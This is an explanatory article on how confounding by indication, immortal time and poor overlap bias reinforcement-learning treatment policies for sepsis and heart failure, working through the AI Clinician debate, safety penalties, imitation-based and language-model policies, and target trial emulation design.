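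The values came from importance sampling, a method of off-policy evaluation that gives most weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy under test. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough formula for converting such values into death rates. If courses lasted as long on average as they did in Boston, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual in-hospital rate of 16.4%, and the learned policy's 84.5 to about 1%. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten deaths, so the evaluation method probably accounts for much of the estimated gain.

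The developers had also built 500 versions of the model and used each to score a "zero-drug" policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. In their critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this policy outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. Taken literally, this means that patients with sepsis would do better on average if nobody treated their blood pressure. This is the same mistake as the "never treat" policy for the thousand patients.

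A month later, the developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that importance sampling discards every patient who received either drug, so the zero-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients. This explanation of the score is convincing, but importance sampling is meant to correct for such differences by giving extra weight to untreated patients in states where doctors usually treat. If the states captured severity, and each contained enough untreated patients, the weighted group would represent everyone. The correction evidently failed for the zero-drug policy, which casts doubt on the method that also produced the 84.5.

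Komorowski and colleagues also argued that the learned policy could not share this bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. If the bias were prominent, they said, the program would mostly have recommended no treatment. This is good evidence against the crudest form of the problem, but an average dose doesn't show which patients get the drug. Most of the recommended vasopressor doses were low, so a policy could start low doses in many moderately ill patients, hold back in the sickest, and still increase overall use.

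Confounding would produce the recommendation to give less fluid if sicker patients get more. However, Komorowski and colleagues cited a feasibility trial in which patients' outcomes suggested a benefit from restricting fluid, and another trial in which starting a vasopressor early controlled shock more often. The policy's general direction could therefore be sensible even though the estimate of its benefit is not credible.

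Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients from the same Boston database. All of these patients had received both fluids and vasopressors, and 40% died. They plotted the treatment that their version recommended for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg much of the time, but the policy recommended no treatment.

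Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one selected patient proves little. They added that leaving out patients who never received the drugs removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start them. They also noticed that the patient's own doctors had accepted a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and thought some outside factor probably explained this. These objections are fair. The plot shows that the method can produce a policy that leaves low pressure untreated, but not how often this happens or whether the published AI Clinician would do the same.

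The critics had also asked for evidence that the table of transition probabilities fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient courses and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with a real rate of 22.5%. But the simulation followed the clinicians' policy, so it provides little evidence about any other policy. The thousand patients also happen to have a death rate of 22.5%. The averages for treated and untreated patients reproduce that rate exactly but rank the two options in the wrong order.

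### Separating confounding from other errors

A policy can also withhold treatment because the records do not show what happens without it. Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on 19,275 patients with sepsis and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores for organ failure. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The records contained no comparable patients who went untreated, so the program rated an untried option above one with known poor results. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

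This is a failure of overlap, and it can happen even when the records describe severity perfectly. The estimate for aggressive treatment may be accurate, while the estimate for no treatment is based on no data. With confounding, the records include many untreated patients, but they were healthier to begin with. Restricting a policy to treatments that doctors often used helps with overlap but doesn't reduce confounding. The AI Clinician's restriction was also fairly loose. According to Komorowski and colleagues, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so in the other 237 they had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

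The same research group found an error in the opposite direction. When their program could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A strange recommendation may therefore reflect the list of available treatments rather than the severity of illness.

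Jeter and colleagues named four other possible causes of the AI Clinician's behaviour: coarse states, four-hour steps, a reward based only on survival, and importance sampling. Coarse states also cause confounding. If the clustering puts patients with and without a recorded sign of severity into the same state, the program learns as if nobody had recorded the sign. This is easier to fix than confounding by a sign that was never recorded, because the information is still in the hospital's records.

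The recommended treatment also often depends on the random starting point used for clustering. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The repeated runs chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

The four-hour steps create another problem. Jeter and colleagues explain that a patient's blood pressure can plunge, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one step. The summary of that step then shows a vasopressor and a normal pressure. They feared that a program would learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. A program could also learn to withhold vasopressors from people who do need them, because the drug could look harmful when patients who have just collapsed are grouped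 with lower-risk patients who have the same average pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise.

The reward is less clearly part of the problem. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure up, so that it would learn why doctors give these drugs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials comparing blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve a short-term measurement can worsen survival. Rewarding higher blood pressure would make the policy treat low pressure more often, but the estimated effect of treatment on survival would be as biased as before.

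The AI Clinician learned its treatments from the transition counts, although parts of the critique read as if it had learned them through importance sampling. The developers used importance sampling afterwards to choose the best of the 500 versions, so a bias in the scores could affect which policy they published. Jeter and colleagues argued that deaths despite full treatment count against the clinicians but hardly count against a policy that would have done something else. Komorowski and colleagues answered that cases where the policy and the clinicians disagree get little weight, whichever side was right. That answer is not reassuring, because the disagreements are likely to be related to the outcomes. A program that learns to avoid treatments followed by death will tend to disagree with doctors about the patients who died.

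### Penalties for hazardous decisions

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to look for dangerous recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them in the Boston records. Two of the four involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which gives a rough idea of how full the circulation is.

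| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Adequate mean pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of excess fluid | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

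Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made hazardous decisions 21,489 times and the original AI Clinician would have made them 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four descriptions, and retrained the policy. The new version would have made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that the first version had left untreated.

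This improves on the original and answers part of the criticism. The AI Clinician did not leave very low blood pressure untreated more often than doctors did. But doctors are a weak standard here, since they left it untreated more than half the time. Even the penalised policy made 88% as many hazardous decisions as doctors did.

Festor and colleagues also found that patients with very low blood pressure were more likely to go untreated if they had less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The researchers suggested that doctors tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise relatively well. If so, this is confounding by indication. Patients with untreated low pressure would often survive, so withholding treatment would look safe in the records. The records include organ failure and lactate, but they may not include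 other signs of wellness that the doctors relied on.

A penalty for withholding treatment doesn't correct this comparison. Suppose the thousand patients all have a mean pressure below 55, and the program's estimated values are 70 for no treatment and 31 for treatment. A penalty of 30 lowers the value of no treatment to 40, so the program still withholds treatment. A penalty of 40 would change its choice, but only for patients with a pressure below 55. For similar patients with a pressure of 56, the values would still be 70 and 31. Such penalties can change the program's choice in the cases experts have thought to describe, but its other choices still depend on the biased estimate.

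The experts' definitions can also be wrong for a particular patient. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly. For instance, doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure unusually high after some brain haemorrhages. The researchers did not assess whether patients did better after the decisions labelled safe. They estimated the value of the penalised policy at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians, but those figures come from off-policy evaluation on the same kind of records. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died.

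### Treatment withdrawn from dying patients

Doctors usually stop a vasopressor because the patient has recovered. They also stop it when a patient is dying and the patient or family has chosen comfort over further treatment. In the data, both decisions may appear only as a dose that falls to zero. Tables of vital signs and doses do not include the reasons for comfort care, such as the patient's wishes and conversations between doctors and family. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this hidden reason the "palliative confounder". They cite a review in which the share of dying intensive-care patients who had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn ranged from 0% to 84%.

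The effect on a policy depends on how the program learns. Patients often die after treatment stops, which makes stopping look dangerous and pushes a program that maximises survival towards more treatment. This is the opposite of the usual effect of confounding by indication. Doctors also sometimes reduce treatment in patients with terrible blood results, and a program that imitates them may learn to do the same for patients who could still recover.

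The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove comfort-care patients by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses those who never received vasopressors or who lived longer than a day. Festor and colleagues accept that some end-of-life patients remained in the data and distorted what the program learned.

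The rule also depends on the outcome, which creates a new bias. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients. Eighty are recovering under active care, and four of them die, a death rate of 5%. The other 20 are receiving comfort care, and all of them die. If the rule removes the 20 comfort-care patients, it will also remove any of the four others who died within a day, including those for whom stopping was a fatal mistake. If three of the four died that soon, one death remains among 77 patients, and the death rate after stopping appears to be 1.3%.

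In an August 2026 preprint, Ren and Liao tested whether programs copy the withdrawal of treatment. They use the term "toxic mimicry" for a policy that reproduces harmful patterns of care, such as reducing treatment as a patient deteriorates. They compared two programs trained on the Boston sepsis records. The first was a Decision Transformer, which predicts the doctors' next dose from the patient's measurements, previous doses and later outcome. The second did not use previous doses. It learned partly from survival, and its training gave extra weight to doses that were unusual for the patient's recorded condition and penalized high value estimates for untested doses.

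By the usual measures, the Decision Transformer was better. Its error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the other program, and its estimated policy value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then tested how each program's recommendations changed when they set patients' lactate to 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, and changed nothing else. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate is high. As lactate rose, the Decision Transformer's recommended treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. The other program's recommended treatment rose steadily by about 10%, for a correlation of +1.00.

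Another test lowered the blood pressure in the programs' input, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and lactate. The second program increased vasopressors more sharply when all three signs worsened, while the Decision Transformer responded nearly the same in both cases. On a newer set of records from the same hospital, the Decision Transformer recommended less vasopressor when the additional signs of shock were present than when only blood pressure fell. A third test added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and the Decision Transformer's doses changed more than the second program's.

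These tests found a disturbing pattern that the standard measures had missed, but they don't show that comfort care caused it. The records have no labels for comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not check whether the pattern disappears without the patients who received it. Ordinary confounding by indication could have a similar effect if the patients who survived with high lactate had needed less treatment. The tests also changed lactate without changing the doses doctors had already given, which produces combinations that may be rare in real patients. The lactate result combines fluids and vasopressors, so it doesn't show which fell.

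The second program's success is also hard to interpret because the program differed from the Decision Transformer in several ways that Ren and Liao did not test separately. Its weights depend on recorded variables, so they cannot distinguish a dose reduced for comfort care from one reduced because a patient had improved. Hiding the previous doses may prevent some copying, but the doctors' reasons are still missing. Ren and Liao describe their tests as a safety screen and say that a policy that passes still needs a trial in patients. They also note that they tested only two programs, using records from one hospital.

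### Imitation, good outcomes and language models

Researchers sometimes turn to imitation because it avoids unreliable estimates of what untried treatments would do. A program that only imitates doctors never compares the outcomes of treated and untreated patients, so confounding cannot make a treatment look harmful. But it copies doctors' decisions without all the information behind them. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, adds that imitation ignores whether patients benefit, so it cannot improve on doctors who don't know how to treat a disease. Learning from outcomes could, but Weisenthal stresses that this is true only if there is no hidden confounding.

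A Decision Transformer is designed to combine the two. It is trained on records that include each patient's outcome, and in use it can be set to give the doses associated with survival. In effect, it copies the care of patients who survived, many of whom were never very ill. In the thousand-patient example, doctors treated 380 of the 1,000 patients (38%) but only 249 of the 775 survivors (32%). A program that copies the care of survivors therefore treats fewer patients than one that copies all the doctors' decisions, even though treatment helps everyone in the example.

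Asking the program for survival should at least filter out most comfort care, because patients who receive it die. Comfort care alone is therefore a weaker explanation for the lactate test result, unless the program received the patients' actual outcomes, including deaths. Ren and Liao do not say which outcome they supplied during the tests.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The model reads the patient's current measurements as text and proposes eight treatments, which may include repeats. A separate program, called a critic, has learned from the records which treatments tend to precede survival. Where possible, it discards proposals whose estimated values are uncertain, then picks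 the one with the highest estimated value.

Because every proposal resembles something a doctor might do, this design helps keep the policy away from treatments that the records don't cover. It offers much less protection against confounding. With the thousand patients, a model without data on severity would propose treatment 38% of the time, and a critic trained on the recorded deaths would score no treatment higher. The policy would therefore treat a patient only if all eight proposals were for treatment (a probability of 0.38⁸, or about 1 in 2,300). The table compares the methods when severity is missing from the records.

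| How the policy chooses | Patients treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, who can see severity | 38% | 22.5% |
| Imitates doctors | 38% | 23.3% |
| Imitates the care of survivors | 32% | 23.8% |
| Picks the best of eight imitated choices | 0.04% | 26.0% |
| Picks the highest recorded value | 0% | 26.0% |

In this example, imitating the doctors does the least harm. The resulting policy treats as many patients as the doctors did, but it doesn't direct treatment to the severely ill, who benefit most. Every method that uses recorded outcomes does more harm, because the bias enters through those outcomes. The ranking could change if some patients received comfort care, where copying doctors is the main danger.

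Pei and colleagues tested their policy on the records of 500 patients not used in training. On a scale from −1 to +1, they estimated its value at 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians' policy. If courses stay about the same length, these values correspond to death rates of roughly 2% and 14%. The patients' actual death rate was 15.2%. As with the AI Clinician, the estimated gain is too large to take at face value. A second estimation method gave a gain about half as big, and among 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the difference from the clinicians' policy could have been due to chance.

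Pei and colleagues warn that unmeasured clinical factors may affect the estimates and that the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision) was low. They also found that replacing the language model with an ordinary numerical model produced a similar gain, so the critic was responsible for most of the gain. More reassuringly, the policy started vasopressors mainly in patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, as a doctor would. This rules out the reversed pattern that Ren and Liao saw, but it can't show whether the sickest patients would get enough of the drug.

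Medical notes may well contain some of the reasons missing from tables of numbers, such as a decision to move to comfort care, but Weisenthal cautions against training language models to imitate the notes. The policy that Pei and colleagues tested did not use notes. Its written reason for each dose comes from a separately trained language model, after the critic has chosen the dose. Pei and colleagues separated the two steps so that a fluent explanation could not influence the treatment. A doctor reading the explanation would see the patient's real lactate and blood pressure cited in support of the dose, even if the critic had chosen it because of a confounded comparison.

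## Posing a treatment question the records can answer

Several of the AI Clinician's problems began before training. Its developers had to decide which patients to include, how to divide up time and how to handle comfort care, and each choice changed which patients the program compared. Target trial emulation is a method for making such choices deliberately. The analyst writes the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the question, then designs an analysis of the records that follows that protocol as closely as the data allow.

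In a randomized trial, staff confirm that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and start counting outcomes at almost the same moment. An analysis of patient records that copies this timing avoids several errors, but it can't copy the random assignment. As Fu (2023) explains in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, the method does not directly solve confounding, so analysts still have to measure confounders and adjust for them.

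*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study albumin, a blood protein that doctors sometimes add to the usual salt solutions (crystalloids) when treating sepsis. Gutman and colleagues adapted it to learn a policy for giving diuretics, which make the body shed fluid, to patients with heart failure whose kidneys begin to fail. The table presents both studies as trial protocols.

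| Design choice | Albumin study | Diuretic study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults in intensive care with sepsis and at least 24 hours of follow-up | Patients admitted for heart failure who develop kidney injury in hospital |
| Moment of decision | First crystalloid | First test showing creatinine more than 0.3 mg/dl above its admission level |
| Options | Crystalloids plus albumin, or crystalloids alone, in the first 24 hours | Reduce the diuretic dose, or maintain or increase it, within 48 hours |
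| Outcome | Death | Return of creatinine towards its admission level |
| Follow-up | 28 days | Up to a week |

### Who is eligible

Eligibility rules remove some confounding. Limiting a study to patients with sepsis excludes people who had no reason to get these fluids, but those who remain still differ in how sick they are, as patients with any shared diagnosis do.

The rules for selecting patients should use only facts known when the treatment decision is made. Doutreligne and colleagues give the example of selecting patients by billing code. Because albumin is expensive, patients who receive it are more likely to have a sepsis code, while patients on crystalloids tend to have one only if they are severely ill. Selecting by code would therefore compare a mixed group on albumin with a very sick group on crystalloids, making albumin look better than it is. The albumin study's own requirement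 of 24 hours' follow-up is a milder case of the same problem, because a doctor starting the first drip doesn't know which patients will still be there a day later.

Analysts should also exclude patients who are already taking the treatment. Earlier treatment may have affected who survived long enough to enter the study, according to *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (2025). The digoxin comparison described above involved existing users.

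### When follow-up begins

Time zero, when follow-up begins, should also be when the patient becomes eligible and the doctor chooses between the options. If follow-up starts before treatment, the treated group has a period of immortal time, during which none of its members can die, because anyone who died then would not have received the treatment.

Suppose 1,000 equally ill patients arrive in intensive care and 100 die on the first day. On the second day, doctors give a useless drug to half of the 900 survivors, and 10% of each half later die. An analyst who counts from arrival finds 45 deaths among the 450 treated patients (10%) and 145 among the 550 untreated patients (26.4%). The drug appears to prevent more than half of deaths because every first-day death falls in the untreated group. If the analyst starts counting on the second day with the 900 survivors, both groups have a death rate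 of 10%.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) describes how Kuehne and colleagues used several study designs to estimate the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. A design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that treated patients had the outcome at little more than half the rate of the others. When the researchers copied the design of an existing trial, the hazard ratio was 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

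This error can also make a policy wrong about which patients benefit most. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* (2023), a study of colon cancer, calls for particular attention to the bias when groups differ in their chances of early death and of treatment. If 200 patients in the example had died on the first day, the useless drug would have appeared to cut the death rate from 40% to 10%. A program would therefore estimate the largest benefit in the groups where early death is most common.

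Starting follow-up at the treatment decision removes immortal time bias, but the patients whom doctors chose to treat may still be sicker than the untreated patients. Immortal time bias usually makes a treatment look better than it is, while confounding by indication usually makes it look harmful. An analysis with both biases can therefore reach a plausible answer by luck.

The alignment is harder when a plan allows time to act, such as "give albumin within 24 hours". A patient who dies in the third hour without albumin had followed both plans, so it would be wrong to count that death only against crystalloids. One solution is to start follow-up at the end of the 24 hours with the patients who are still alive, but the study then can't show what albumin does on the first day.

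### What the doctor knew

The analysis should describe each patient using only information available at time zero. Suppose doctors treat 100 of 200 similar patients, and the treatment works by lowering lactate. Six hours later, lactate is high in 20 treated patients and 60 untreated ones. Whether treated or not, half of the patients with high lactate die and a tenth of the others do, so 18 treated patients and 34 untreated ones die. But an analyst who compares patients with the same six-hour lactate finds no benefit, because that comparison leaves out the treatment's effect on lactate.

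Later measurements can also make a prediction look more useful than it is. In an appendix to the preprint of the albumin study, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict death from measurements that included some taken in the hours after treatment began. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy fell by 10 points when they gave it only measurements from before the first crystalloid, the only ones a doctor would have when choosing the fluid.

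Restricting the inputs in this way prevents both errors, but it does nothing about unrecorded severity.

### Comparing two treatments

In the thousand-patient example, comparing treated with untreated patients produced a bias of 28.5 points. Comparing two treatments for the same indication avoids much of this bias. Suppose the 380 treated patients had each received one of two equally good drugs. Doctors gave drug A to 150 severe and 40 mild patients, and drug B to 170 severe and 20 mild ones. The death rates are 32.6% for drug A and 36.3% for drug B, so drug B wrongly looks worse, but by only 3.7 points.

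*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (2026) reports that researchers recommend such active comparators to deal with confounding by indication, and notes that time zero is hard to choose for people who never start a treatment. When everyone starts one of two drugs, the first dose is an obvious time zero for both groups.

However, the comparison answers a narrower question. It can help a doctor choose between drugs A and B, but not decide whether to give either. It also offers little protection against confounding by indication if doctors give one of the drugs only after the other has failed.

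### Outcomes and comfort care

The outcome should matter to patients, and the analyst should count it over the same period in both groups. If a study counts only deaths in hospital, a treatment can appear to save lives because dying patients who receive it are discharged sooner. Counting all deaths within 28 days avoids this problem but doesn't correct for the groups' different risks at the start.

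Patients who move to comfort care need an explicit rule, because their doses fall to zero for a different reason than the doses of patients who recover. The AI Clinician's developers used a rule that depended partly on whether the patient soon died. A trial could not use that rule, since nobody knows at enrolment who will die. A trial could exclude patients who had already chosen comfort care and keep everyone else, including those who chose it later. In the earlier example of 100 patients whose vasopressors stopped, the trial's rule would give the correct death rate of 5%.

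The protocol also needs to cover later changes. It could, for example, define a plan as "continue treatment unless the patient chooses comfort care", so that stopping for this reason counts as following the plan. Both rules require a dated record of the choice. If the data set has no such record, a question about starting treatment in the first few hours is probably safer than one about stopping it.

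### When doctors treat nearly everyone

A well-designed question can still be unanswerable if doctors rarely choose one of the options. Suppose doctors treat all 400 severe patients in the thousand-patient example. The records then contain no untreated severe patients, so their death rate without treatment could be anything from 0% to 100%. Under the policy "never treat", between 60 and 460 of the 1,000 patients could die. A model will still produce an estimate for untreated severe patients, but only by extrapolating from the mild ones.

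If doctors treat nearly all severe patients, the few exceptions provide little evidence about what happens without treatment. If two severe patients go untreated, and each has a 50% risk of death, there is a one in four chance that both survive. The observed death rate without treatment would then be 0%, and a program could learn to withhold treatment from every severe patient. The two patients may also be unusual, for instance because they looked much healthier than their test results suggested.

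Gutman and colleagues recommend studying questions on which doctors lack clear guidelines. If doctors follow a guideline closely, nearly all similar patients get the same treatment, and the records contain almost no evidence about the alternative. Without a clear guideline, similar patients are more likely to get different treatments, and doctors are more likely to want advice.

To check overlap, analysts estimate each patient's propensity score and plot the scores of treated and untreated patients. If the two distributions barely overlap, Gutman and colleagues advise reconsidering the question, because probably no statistical method can answer it reliably. They also consider it a warning sign when a propensity model separates the two groups perfectly, although such accuracy would be welcome in an ordinary prediction model. If only some patients have extreme scores, the analyst can describe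 them and ask clinicians whether they treat nearly all such patients the same way.

A comparison can be unfair even when a plot shows good overlap. If the thousand-patient records lack severity, every patient has a propensity score of 0.38 and overlap looks perfect. Including severity changes the scores to 0.8 in one severity group and 0.1 in the other. Doutreligne and colleagues explain that adding variables makes hidden confounding less plausible but can weaken overlap. Variables that affect only the choice of treatment, which may include the doctor on duty, weaken overlap without removing any confounding, so analysts should leave them out.

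### Choosing the time step

A policy that makes repeated decisions needs a time zero for each one. With the usual four-hour steps, 72 hours of intensive care contain 18 decisions. Critics of the AI Clinician pointed out that a step of that length can hide a sudden fall in blood pressure. Describing the patient only by measurements from before the step puts events in the right order, but it leaves out a fall that prompted a dose during the step. The program therefore cannot adjust for this sign of severity, even though the hospital recorded it.

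Shorter steps reduce this problem but create others. Hospitals may repeat blood tests only a few times a day, so hourly steps often reuse old results. Shorter steps also mean more decisions, so fewer patients receive care that matches a given policy throughout. If doctors had a 90% chance of agreeing with a policy at each step, independently of earlier steps, 15% of patients would match it through 18 steps but only 0.05% through 72. The real loss would be smaller, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next.

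In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours while keeping the rest of the learning method the same. A dose spread over four hours is a different action from a dose given in one, so they devised ways to convert actions between step lengths, which let them score each policy on data divided into steps of other lengths. They conclude that the evidence supports alternatives to the four-hour convention. Because their comparison relies on past records, it can't establish which step length would be best for patients. A sensible starting point for choosing the step length is how often doctors on the ward reconsider a dose.

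### Albumin and the effect of design choices

The albumin study is a useful test because randomised trials had already addressed the question. The pooled trials found no clear effect of albumin on death within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). Doutreligne and colleagues tested whether they could get a similar answer from the records of 18,421 patients at the Boston hospital, 3,559 of whom received albumin.

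Every patient received crystalloids, which provided a time zero for both groups, but doctors had reasons for adding albumin for some patients. In the first 24 hours, 80% of the albumin group received vasopressors, compared with 42% of the others, and the albumin group had higher organ-failure scores. However, it also had fewer emergency admissions (31% against 57%) and half the rate of metastatic cancer. Because the albumin group was sicker in some ways and healthier in others, even the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

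The researchers then changed one part of the analysis at a time.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated effect of albumin on deaths |
|---|---|
| 24-hour treatment window, all 24 confounders, flexible model | Little or none, as in the trials |
| 72-hour window | Markedly more beneficial |
| Antibiotics left out | Almost unchanged |
| Vital signs, blood tests and severity scores left out | Considerably biased |
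| Only age, sex, race, insurance and type of admission included | Close to the unadjusted comparison |
| Linear models in place of flexible ones | Fewer deaths with albumin |

The first change illustrates immortal time. With the 24-hour window, patients who received albumin got it an average of 6.7 hours after their first crystalloid. A longer window gives patients more time to die before they can receive albumin. Doutreligne and colleagues conclude that timing, confounders and the statistical model matter about equally. Neglecting any one of the three invalidated the estimate, while imperfect but reasonable choices caused only small errors.

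These results support careful design, but the researchers knew the answer in advance and used it to judge which analysis was best. An analyst with a new question has no known answer to check against. The trials' confidence interval is also wide enough to include a 20% reduction in the odds of death, so agreement with the trials doesn't show which analysis is correct.

A treatment policy must also identify which patients benefit, and matching the trials' average effect is only weak evidence that an analysis can do this. The main analysis found that albumin helped patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, as well as men and people over 60. One trial had found a similar pattern for shock, with albumin multiplying the risk of death by 0.87 in patients with shock and by 1.13 in those without, although the second figure was compatible with no effect.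 But when Doutreligne and colleagues used a more flexible model for the last step, the estimated effect had the same sign in every subgroup, which is inconsistent with an average effect near zero.

### Diuretics in heart failure with kidney injury

Gutman and colleagues set four preconditions for learning a policy: a single decision at a well-defined time, a small number of options, no clear guidelines, and an outcome clinicians consider meaningful. They spent several months discussing the diuretic question with clinicians and watching them work. Diuretics relieve the congestion that heart failure causes, but removing too much fluid can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. Doctors have no clear rule for balancing this benefit against the risk.

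The researchers found 2,157 suitable hospital stays between 2004 and 2015 and described each with about 200 variables, including every factor the clinicians said might affect their choice. They set aside 530 stays for testing. The outcome was the percentage of the rise in creatinine that had reversed at the last test within a week, with 100% meaning a full return to the admission level.

The policy can defer, making no recommendation and leaving the decision to the doctor. It defers if a patient's propensity score is below 0.21 or above 0.9, which left 461 of the 530 test patients eligible for a recommendation. A stricter version also defers if the treatment could be either helpful or harmful once the analyst allows for some hidden confounding. This excluded another 139 patients, so the stricter version deferred for more than a third of the test group.

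The analysis allowed for only a little hidden confounding, roughly enough for an unrecorded factor to change the odds of treatment by about 10%. In the thousand-patient example, learning that a patient's illness is severe raises the odds of treatment more than sixfold. Deferral protects patients for whom the data are thin, but it can miss patients whose estimates are confounded.

The researchers estimated the policy values below with the less strict version. The second column gives the share of the creatinine rise that reversed.

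| Policy | Estimated reversal |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | 22.1% |
| Maintain or increase every patient's dose | 13.4% |
| Reduce every patient's dose | 37.6% |
| Learned policy, boosted trees | 40.9% |
| Learned policy, linear model | 45.8% |

The linear policy beat the clinicians' policy in 9,972 of 10,000 resamplings of the test data, but it beat "reduce every patient's dose" in only 8,058. Most of the estimated gain therefore comes from reducing doses more often, and there is only weak evidence that personal recommendations add anything. The policies based on different models also agreed only slightly about which patients benefit, and Gutman and colleagues themselves list such low agreement as a warning sign.

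Personalized recommendations might still help by protecting the heart. The researchers estimated that reducing every dose would lead to more readmissions for heart failure within 30 days than current care, and the linear policy performed similarly. The policy based on boosted trees appeared to reduce readmissions and improve kidney function. However, patients who died within 30 days could not be readmitted, so the readmission rate may be misleading.

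Confounding by indication could also explain why reducing the dose appears beneficial. If doctors maintain diuretics in patients with the worst congestion, and those patients' kidneys recover less well because their hearts are weaker, higher doses will appear to harm the kidneys. The ward visits and the long list of variables make this less likely but don't rule it out. Doctors could also respond to new test results during the 48-hour window, but the model used only information from before it began. The study also combined "maintain" and "increase", which are different treatments. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the assumption that a treatment means the same thing for everyone, and they planned to separate the two in later work.

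### When to narrow or abandon the question

Gutman and colleagues use the term "exit point" for a point at which the analyst should consider stopping. The first can come before anyone extracts data, if clinicians can't agree on when they make the decision or what the options are. Narrowing the question may help. For example, the question of how to manage fluids in sepsis has no single time zero, but it gains one when narrowed to whether a patient should get albumin with the first crystalloids.

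The team also has reason to stop if clinicians name an important influence on their choice that the data set doesn't contain, even indirectly. A larger sample from the same hospital system won't help. The team could extract the missing information from medical notes, start recording it for future patients, or switch to a question that depends less on it, such as a choice between two drugs.

A simulation can help show whether there are enough patients to learn a good policy. Gutman and colleagues kept the real patients and treatments but invented the outcomes, so they knew the best possible policy. Their linear method achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over the doctors' decisions. They deliberately made the conditions favourable by having treatment effects follow a simple formula based on recorded variables. Success under these conditions is only a minimum requirement, but a method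 that fails is unlikely to work on real outcomes.

The results can also show that the question was too ambitious. If a fixed rule such as "reduce every dose" does as well as the learned policy, the records may support a trial of that rule but not a personalised system. If the estimated effect changes sign when the analyst makes a reasonable change to the treatment window, the records don't support either. And if the policy has to defer to doctors on most of the patients they are uncertain about, it offers doctors little help, however well it scores on the rest.

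## Adjusting for the severity that was recorded

After deciding who is eligible and when follow-up starts, the analyst still has to make the treated and untreated patients comparable. In the thousand-patient example, adjusting for severity alone is enough. Real records hold hundreds of variables, and adjusting for the wrong ones can create a bias that the raw comparison did not have.

### Choosing the variables

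A confounder has to influence the treatment decision, so Gutman and colleagues advise narrowing the search by finding out what information the decision-maker had at the time. If doctors on a ward start vasopressors when a patient's skin turns blotchy, blotchy skin belongs on the list of possible confounders whether or not the database records it.

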